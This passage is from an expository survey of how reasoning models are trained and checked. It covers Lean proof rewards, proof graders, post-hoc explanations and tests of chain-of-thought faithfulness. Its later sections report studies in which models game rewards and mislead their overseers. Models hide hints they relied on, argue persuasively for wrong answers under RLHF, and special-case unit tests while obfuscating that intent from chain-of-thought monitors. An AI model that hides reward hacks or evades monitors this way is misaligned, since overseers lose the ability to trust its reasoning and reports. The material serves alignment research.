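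Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and one of the failures has five tactics, the third of them faulty. Ordinary GRPO gives every token of that failure an advantage of −0.58. The new reward adds −0.30 to the first token of each of the first two tactics and −0.35 to the first token of each of the other three, so sound tactics lose almost as much as faulty ones. In the successful attempt, the first token of each tactic gets an extra 0.75 in addition to the usual +1.73. Most of the extra reward therefore gives more weight to the choice of tactic, whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and little of it separates good steps from bad ones.

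The table shows the share of theorems that a 7-billion-parameter model proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mainly high-school competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics.

| Training reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Finished proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with the same penalty for sound and faulty tactics | 58.7% | 18.1% |

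The combination beat the plain reward by about three problems on MiniF2F and tied it on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, it led by 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. Removing the distinction between sound and faulty tactics lowered the score by only half a point on MiniF2F, which fits the arithmetic above, and by 0.9 points on ProofNet. Rewarding tactics alone barely helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. A model can write valid tactics without getting closer to finishing a proof, so it also needs the reward for finishing.

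*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports similar results with three other detailed rewards. One based on the number of tactics helped slightly. The other two, based on how much each tactic automates and how far it reduces the number of open goals, did slightly worse than rewarding only success or failure. The number of open goals is a doubtful measure of progress because a good proof often begins by splitting one goal into several.

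Errors may be more useful as training examples than as something to penalize. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) point out that Lean datasets consist almost entirely of correct proofs. They train models on faulty proofs paired with repairs and explanations.

Provers have improved quickly even with coarse rewards. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent had each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. AxiomProver and Aristotle had also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A reader can trust such a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

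### Good answers, poor proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot parse. Answer keys are little help either. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) points out that many proof problems have no final answer to check, and that a correct answer would not show that the proof is valid.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs. The leading models of the time matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for numerical answers, but they did much worse at writing proofs. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem, and two experts graded each solution out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The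 other seven averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The models called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. Generalizing from small cases works well when only the answer counts. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfies the condition, then gave only 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that always rewards one final answer in a box. That is a plausible explanation for this error, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

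The researchers also asked three models to grade the solutions, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to guide them, but none graded reliably enough to be a good source of reward. Both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave far too many points. For example, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. The third model, o4-mini, came closer to the experts but favoured solutions from OpenAI models, including its own.

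### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to train a better grader and then to train a prover against it. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and paid mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The grader reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader earns

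$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns full marks even if every fault it lists is imaginary. The grader can therefore be right for the wrong reasons, just as a model rewarded only for its answers can. To address this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader on experts' assessments of the first grader's reports. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, so an invented fault lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second grader, which helped set the reward, also produced these quality figures, so they are weaker evidence than an expert's assessment would be.

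The prover also had to learn to judge its own work. Without special training it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader easily found faults. In training, it writes a proof, then an analysis of the proof with a score. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

provided that the response has the right format. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ measures how close the prover's own score comes to that one, multiplied by the second grader's mark for the analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the possible rewards include these:

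| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives some reward for reporting a fatal flaw in its proof, none for claiming that the flawed proof is correct, and much more for fixing the flaw before submitting the proof. Training therefore encourages the prover to find and repair faults. The prover can still be rewarded for a flawed proof if the grader misses the flaw.

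As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. The grader examines each new proof many times, and the second grader checks every report of a fault. If the second grader confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof is labelled correct. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. However, a fault that the grader misses every time enters the training data labelled as sound reasoning.

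For competition problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs of each problem and graded each proof 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones to fix the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit for a fifth. Both results are gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

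These results came only months after those of Petrov and colleagues, but under very different conditions. The models in the earlier study had one try at each solution, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 could write and grade thousands of drafts. Shao and colleagues also trained the grader and the prover together, so the scores don't show how much the second grader or the self-grading improved the model.

The rewards for the prover and both graders apply to the final response, so training supervises the soundness of the presented solution and leaves the chain of thought before it unsupervised.

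### How reliable the grading is now

Grading proofs remains difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking olympiad proofs still depends mainly on expert inspection. They had experts grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and compared those grades with the ones many automatic graders gave. Their own method treats the possible scores as options to investigate and divides its effort among them. It improved on the best earlier grader by 26.4% on a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, and reduced the grading error by 14%.

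Experts also have trouble grading proofs of research-level problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test whose organisers paid mathematicians to grade AI proofs of such problems. The graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that usually takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal might. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores depended partly on judgement.

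### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

With Lean, no one has to judge whether the steps of a proof are valid, but someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, the false equation 36/64 = 3/4 has a valid proof in Lean if the type of number isn't specified. Lean treats whole numbers as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so both sides equal 0.

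The mistake is easy to spot in that case, but it might not be in a statement with a dozen definitions. Mistranslated statements did no harm as practice for AlphaProof, but when a user's question is mistranslated, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on benchmarks whose statements people had formalised by hand.

Many subjects have no agreed rules to formalise. The students who wrote EntailmentBank's trees had to use steps that "a person would typically infer". This standard suits school science, but people can still disagree about whether a step meets it. For medical advice or a business plan, people may disagree about which considerations are relevant. A pair of graders like DeepSeek's could use a rubric to score such work, but experts would first have to agree on enough scores to train the graders.

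A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who needs only the theorem, but someone who wants to know how the model reasons would have to read its chain of thought, which neither Lean nor DeepSeek's graders checked.

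## Explanations written after the answer as a training signal

Justifying a known answer is usually easier than finding an unknown one, so post-hoc explanations are easy to produce as training text. An annotator can write one in a single sentence, and a model can generate millions. Researchers began training on them well before reasoning models existed, hoping that models trained to give reasons would also learn to use them.

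### Explaining before or after the label

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the annotator explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Annotators saw the correct label before they wrote, so all of these explanations are post hoc.

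Explanations are at least harder to guess than labels. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, so a network can often guess the label without reading the first sentence of a pair. A network that saw only the second sentence labelled 66 of 100 test pairs correctly, but a similar network got fewer than 7 of the 100 explanations right.

Camburu and colleagues then compared two designs. In one, a model chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. In the other, a model wrote an explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

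| Design | Right labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | none written |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Training a model to explain its label after choosing it had no effect on the labels, and about two-thirds of the explanations for correct labels were wrong. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. Part of that improvement may be due to model selection rather than the order, because the researchers picked the label-first model for its labels and the explanation-first models for their explanations.

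Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from the explanation-first design is more likely to rest on the right reasons. The label in that design does depend on the explanation, but the explanation's wording often reveals the label. Annotators tended to write "X implies Y" for one label and "just because X doesn't mean Y" for another, and a network that read only the human explanations identified the label 96.83% of the time. The explaining network could therefore compute a label by some shortcut and encode it in the wording of the explanation.

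### Explanations that carry missing information

In other early experiments, training models to write explanations also did not improve their performance on the task itself. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations while its answers stay the same. They suggest that a pretrained model may already have, or be able to infer, the information in the explanation.

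Researchers invented a task with a hidden rule to find out when explanations do help. The model sees a row of 20 integers, such as one that begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, and has to answer yes or no. The explanation is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which gives the rule for any row starting with 962. If the second integer is 1, the answer depends on whether the row has more 80s than 40s; if it is 2, the answer depends on whether the row has more 17s than 27s. There were 500 such rules, with ten training rows for each.

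A model trained on rows and answers alone got about 62% right. A model that could also look up explanations from other training rows got over 98%. Ten times as many training rows without explanations brought accuracy only to 87%. (Hase and Bansal never gave the model the explanation for the row it was judging, since an explanation can reveal the answer.)

On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, the same method brought no significant improvement. With all of e-SNLI for training, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41%, which is within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal infer that real explanations must have failed at least one of six conditions. An explanation has to supply something the model cannot easily infer from the input and that also applies to other examples. The model needs an easy clue to which explanations are relevant, such as the 962, and a way to interpret them. The parts of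 the system that find and use explanations must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

The condition about interpretation is the most instructive. In one test, Hase and Bansal attached only the two integers that the model should count, which the model received as two more numbers at the end of a row of numbers. Even with so direct an explanation, accuracy stayed near 75%, probably because the model answered yes whenever either pair of integers satisfied the rule. In another test, the relevant and irrelevant pairs always agreed during training. Explanations then failed to steer the model towards the relevant pair, because both pairs predicted every training answer equally well.

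### Asking a model to justify the right answer

People or a program wrote the explanations in these studies, but in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) the model wrote its own. The model repeatedly learns to imitate its own attempts that reach the right answer, as in DeepMind's expert iteration on final answers. The loop eventually stalls because questions the model always gets wrong contribute no training text.

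Their remedy, called rationalisation, is to show the model the right answer to each failed question as a hint and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. They then delete the hint and train on the result as if the model had reached the answer unaided. Ordinary attempts draw the reasoning $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, while rationalisation draws it from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the right answer. Reasoning that leads to $y$ is far more common in the second distribution.

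The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalisation supplied reasoning for a further 8.5% of the training questions. On grade-school mathematics it added only 0.5%, because the model could seldom write working that led to the answer even when given it. The model with rationalisation solved about eight more of the 1,319 mathematics problems, but it also trained for ten more rounds. Rationalisation helped most with adding whole numbers, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round.

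Like other outcome supervision, STaR accepts bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. Rationalisation makes this more likely, because the model is given the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so about one random guess in five also passes. Zelikman and colleagues found circular reasoning behind some correct answers. The model would state that the answer must have a certain property and that one option had it, without explaining why the option had it. Even one of the worked examples in the prompt was nearly as circular, justifying "grocery cart" as the place for grapes before checkout by calling it the option that made the most sense for holding groceries.

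Readers' judgments were not a reliable check either. Crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones for the same questions. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and do not claim that the model reasoned as well as a person.

Training on bad reasoning did harm models in some conditions. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts instead of using rationalisation, they got more right answers with wrong working. Models trained on these attempts did worse, and in arithmetic their working became nonsense. When a model has to write its working before its answer, poor working leads to wrong answers.

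### Accuracy gains from scrambled reasons

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) separated the effect of the reasoning in a justification from the effect of its words. Distillation means training a small model, the student, on text from a larger one, the teacher. The researchers gave the teacher each question with its correct answer and had it write a justification. They trained some students to write the justification before the answer and others to write it after. In further runs, they shuffled the words of every justification.

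For GPT-2, the smallest student, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 63.11% after training on answers alone. With justifications it was:

| Training text | Justification before the answer | Justification after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.20% | 70.92% |
| Words shuffled | 34.56% | 69.56% |

The same pattern held for two larger students and two other sets of questions. Justifications helped more when they came after the answer, even though a student trained this way can stop once it has answered and never write one. The shuffled text helped nearly as much as intact justifications when it came after the answer, but it severely hurt performance when it came before, because the student had to generate jumbled words and then base its answer on them.

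Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few words of each justification were enough for training. They kept only the words that they estimated had the most influence on the answer. Student models trained with those words after the answer scored 71.30%, and 71.24% when the words were shuffled. The choice of words did matter, since students scored only 63.81% when the words were chosen by a simple measure of similarity.

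One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. To predict "strength" and "throw" after the answer, the student has to connect the question with those ideas, and training it to do so adjusts the same parameters that produce the answer. That would explain how training on explanations can improve a student's answers even though it writes each explanation after the answer.

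Shuffled justifications contain no argument, yet they raised accuracy almost as much as intact ones, so an improvement in accuracy is poor evidence that a student has learned its teacher's reasons. Students trained on intact justifications may also have learned the arguments, but to find out, a researcher would have to grade their explanations separately, as Camburu and colleagues did, or test the students on cases where the stated reason and a shortcut give different answers.

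Hase and Bansal's conditions suggest why explanations helped these students but made no difference to label accuracy in e-SNLI. The students were small and had only thousands of questions to learn from, and the teacher's explanations supplied information about the world that the students lacked. The e-SNLI network already had over half a million labelled pairs.

### Repairing proofs and copying exact traces

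More recent experiments show that training a model to write explanations can make it worse at the task itself. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset of faulty Lean proofs, trained models to explain the error, suggest a fix and then write the corrected proof. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way repaired 27.4% of the test proofs in one attempt, compared with 31.2% when it was trained on repairs alone. Two 8-billion-parameter provers also did better without explanations. One repaired 36.7% without them and 34.6% with them, and the other repaired 36.9% without them and 31.9% with them.

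The model that wrote the explanations was often given the intended correction, so its explanations resemble STaR's rationalisations. When the researchers had created an error by swapping in a wrong theorem, the model was given the names of both theorems and told to contrast them. That would be much harder for a student given only the faulty proof and the error message.

The explanations did help another model, though. DeepSeek succeeded 29% of the time when given a faulty proof and an explanation from the trained 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 4% when the explanation came from the same model before training. DeepSeek and the trained model together also did better than either alone. It is unclear how much of this came from explaining the error, because the training text paired each diagnosis with a suggested fix, sometimes down to the tactic and line to replace, so the explanations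 may have helped by giving DeepSeek the solution.

In reasoning models, the summary that users see in place of the chain of thought is the equivalent of a post-hoc explanation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact reasoning traces from competitors who might train on them. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first by imitation and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI uses this result to justify withholding the traces. O'Shei criticises the policy because users also need the traces to notice when an agent is going wrong.

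This is consistent with what Wadhwa and colleagues found about text that comes before the answer. A reasoning model has to produce and then rely on its own chain of thought, so its training text must show how to continue from each point, including how to check a result and abandon a bad idea. A summary leaves most of that out. The data company Snorkel AI describes an experiment that suggests the same. Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the structure of the reasoning mattered more than the content of individual steps.

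### Testing whether an explanation names the cause

A student can learn to write good explanations without following them, so researchers need to find out what produced an answer. They can change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together, but they cannot simply read the cause from the network's activations.

Suppose a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 and writes "divide both by 16". A researcher could add a note to the question saying that a professor thinks the answer is 1/5. If the model then answers 1/5 and its explanation describes only a division, the explanation has left out the note that changed the answer. The researcher could also cut the reasoning off after its first line and ask for the answer. If the answer is still 1/4, the model didn't need the rest of the reasoning. Or the researcher could change a line to "64 divided by 16 is 5" and let the model continue.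 If the model still answers 1/4, it either ignored the line or noticed the mistake.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biases in the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 sets of reasoning questions, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points as the models moved towards the answers the prompts favoured. The researchers read 426 explanations for these biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

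The explanations were often plausible. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" made sense. Without the bias, it explained that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box and answered that the sentence was plausible. With the bias, it explained that the phrase comes from American football or golf and answered that the sentence was implausible. The model wrote both explanations as chains of thought, before its answer, but the biased one was in substance a post-hoc explanation because the prompt had already determined the answer.

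In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots brought no benefit, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come from extra computing time. On most tasks, larger models depended on their reasoning less, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

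These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text. A model could reason accurately on the page about a question that it could also answer at a glance, and it would fail the test for having nothing at stake. A model whose answer always follows its text could still have chosen the text to suit a conclusion it had reached earlier. (The step-by-step provers of 2020 to 2022 avoided some of this difficulty by letting the answer depend only on recorded steps.)

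### Hints in reasoning models

Those models came before training on outcomes made long chains of thought common. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the hint test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it more often than the ordinary chat models used for comparison. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

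Chen and colleagues also tracked faithfulness during outcome training on mathematics and programming. It rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on a harder one, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively despite further training. A plausible explanation is that training made the model rely more on its chain of thought for hard problems, and some of that habit carried over to questions with hints. The reward did not depend on whether the model mentioned what had influenced it.

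In a further experiment, models received a reward for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. They learned to exploit these hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. Outcome training can therefore teach a model a reward hack without teaching it to write the hack down, at least when the hack requires only a quick reading of the prompt.

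METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based a reply on that last qualification. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that copying an answer from a hint takes no reasoning, so it need not show up in the chain of thought. METR's researchers made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out before it could use one. When a model could not use a hint without written reasoning, its chain of thought nearly always showed the working. The researchers also built an automatic detector that read the chain of thought and could usually tell that a model had used a hint, even when the model never acknowledged it.

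METR's result and Chen's are compatible. METR's is somewhat reassuring for someone watching for complicated sabotage, which a model would have to plan in writing. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a job applicant's name swayed a recommendation, because such a prejudice needs no planning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. For example, if a colleague's remark reminds a doctor of a rare disease and blood tests then confirm it, the doctor can write an honest report that cites only the tests. The objection is weaker when the hint is wrong and the model adjusts its reasoning to fit it, as in the Rooney example. It also doesn't excuse a model that denies seeing the hint. *Can We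 Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which also reports systematic underreporting, describes earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question and then gave the answer the hint had supplied.

Newer tests don't use planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time, sometimes with different facts. GPT-4o-mini did this 13% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, 0.04%. Reasoning models look far better on this measure than in the hint tests, but it detects only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction.

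In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train a model to unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then ask it the question again without showing it the old reasoning. If the answer changes, the knowledge in that step probably helped produce the original answer. Deleting the step from the written reasoning could not establish this, because the knowledge would remain in the model. The method's weakness is that it is hard to make a model unlearn only one fact.

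### Rewarding an explanation for its effect on a reader

The explanations described so far are examples for a model to imitate. A trainer can also reward an explanation for its effect on a reader, so the results of training depend on which reader is used.

Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, tried this with another network as the reader. A generator network saw a question and wrote a few words, which a classifier used to choose an answer. The generator learned only from whether the classifier chose correctly. If the classifier was a capable language model, it could ignore the words and answer the question itself. The two networks could also come to use words without their ordinary meanings.

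To prevent this, Latcinnik and Berant used a very simple classifier that never saw the question and chose the answer most similar to the generator's words. The generator then had to write words related to the answer, which made its text more meaningful but lowered accuracy. The best version got 58.0% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, compared with 71.0% for a network that answered directly. About seven points of the difference came from restricting how the question and the answers could interact, and the rest from passing all the information through a few words.

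People are a different kind of reader because they can be persuaded. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model earns reward for responses that people are likely to approve of. The tasks were to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and to write programs. The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs, giving them three to ten minutes for each.

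After training, people approved of the responses more often, but the responses were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and by 18.3 for the programs. On the passages, the model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. Its programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones were more likely to pass the simple tests that a person in a hurry would run.

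A model can learn to deceive reviewers without being asked to. If a reviewer accepts a wrong answer with a good argument 60% of the time and with a poor one 30% of the time, a model that cannot find the right answer doubles its average reward by improving the argument. A model that can find the right answer may earn just as much by giving it honestly. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that are too hard for the model, which are also the ones that reviewers find hardest to check. The time limits matter too. Reviewers with a whole day would probably have caught more of the errors, but few companies could afford them.

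### Training the reader alongside the writer

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions to grade-school math problems easier to check. They first found that after they trained a strong model only for right answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before the training.

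Their remedy is a game. A small model, the verifier, reads a solution and gives it a score $v$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In simplified form, with $c = 1$ for a right final answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{helpful}} = c\,v, \qquad R_{\text{sneaky}} = (1-c)\,v.$$

The helpful prover earns reward for right answers that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong answers that convince it. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on solutions from both provers, labelled using an answer key, and the provers start again against the improved verifier.

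Suppose the sneaky prover reduces 36/64 to 3/4 by "cancelling the common 6", and the verifier scores this solution 0.7. That reward trains the prover to use the trick more often. In the next round, the verifier learns that such solutions are wrong, and its score for them drops to 0.1. A helpful prover that cancels the sixes in 16/64 will then also receive about 0.1, even though its answer is right, while "divide both by 16" might score 0.9. Checking only the final answer would miss the bad step in 16/64, but the verifier can penalize it after training on the same trick in other problems.

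Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. Although only the small verifier had taken part in training, people also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement is the reverse of what Wen and colleagues saw, mainly because the verifier keeps learning which solutions fooled it. Human reviewers in ordinary RLHF seldom find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

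The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only to get right answers. The method also needs an answer key, so it does not yet cover the disputed questions on which persuasion is most worrying. The evidence for it comes from one set of school problems. The game also does not make explanations faithful. A prover that found its answer by an obscure route can write up a simpler one, as mathematicians do, and the verifier will score it higher.

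### Rewarding confessions separately

A model usually loses reward for honestly describing a bad method. If one grader sees both an answer and the admission "I wrote code that only passes the tests", the admission lowers the score. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded the answer and the admission separately. After a version of GPT-5 finished its answer, they asked it for a confession, a report on whether it had followed the letter and the spirit of its instructions. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and that reward did not affect the reward for the answer.

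If a model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets full marks for the confession. Denying the cheating would not raise its reward for the answer and could lower its marks for the confession. DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewarded its prover for admitting flaws, but those admissions were about the quality of a proof and counted towards a single total score.

The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as hacking a grader or ignoring an instruction. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about a fifth of those. In one training run with a weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader in its answers but kept admitting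 this in its confessions.

Most of the missed confessions seem to have come from confusion rather than concealment. The model had misread an instruction or did not know that its answer was wrong, and rewarding honesty cannot make a model report what it does not know. A confession is also still a post-hoc explanation, and a judge cannot always check whether such an explanation is true. Honesty is the easier way to earn the reward when the judge can check the confession against the transcript, as it can when a model edits a test file. But if a model uses a hint without mentioning it in its reasoning, the transcript does not show what caused the answer, and the judge can only reward the confession for sounding honest.

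## Training runs in which private reasoning was rewarded or penalised

A model often writes about a plan in its chain of thought before carrying it out, whereas it can confess only afterwards. Developers therefore have monitors, usually other language models, read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. Once a monitor works well, they may want to add its verdict to the reward, so that the model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat. But this penalty might change what the model writes without changing what it does.

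Suppose a model must write a program that passes some tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a program that special-cases the tests always passes. Passing earns 1 point, but a monitor removes that point if the chain of thought mentions special-casing.

| What the model does | What it writes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | Describes the attempt | 0.4 |
| Special-cases the tests | Mentions it | 0 |
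| Special-cases the tests | Does not mention it | 1 |

If the model mentions the cheat in a fraction $q$ of its cheating attempts, cheating earns an average reward of $1-q$. At $q = 0.95$ the average is 0.05, so training at first favours honest work. But cheating earns a reward only when the reasoning leaves out the cheat, so training also lowers $q$. If $q$ falls below 0.6 before training eliminates the cheating, cheating earns more than honest work, and the monitor catches less and less of it.

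### An early gain and a later loss

OpenAI saw both phases in an experiment it published in 2025. Its researchers gave a reasoning agent partly written code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. The agent alternated between writing a chain of thought and taking actions such as viewing or editing files. A monitor that read the reasoning, the actions and the final outputs was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. This monitoring mattered because the agent discovered two reward hacks during training that affected nearly all the environments.

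The researchers then made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents still hacked at a significant rate but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention, which the researchers called obfuscated reward hacking. Because it is hard to tell when reasoning has become obfuscated, they suggested that developers may have to leave the chain of thought alone and give up the early gain, a loss they called a monitorability tax.

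### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI added the monitor to the reward on purpose, but Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which graders accidentally had access to a model's reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects these cases. The reward function had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders also had access to the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

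Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one of them 99.98% of the time. If 0.01% are faulty, it will contain one only about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

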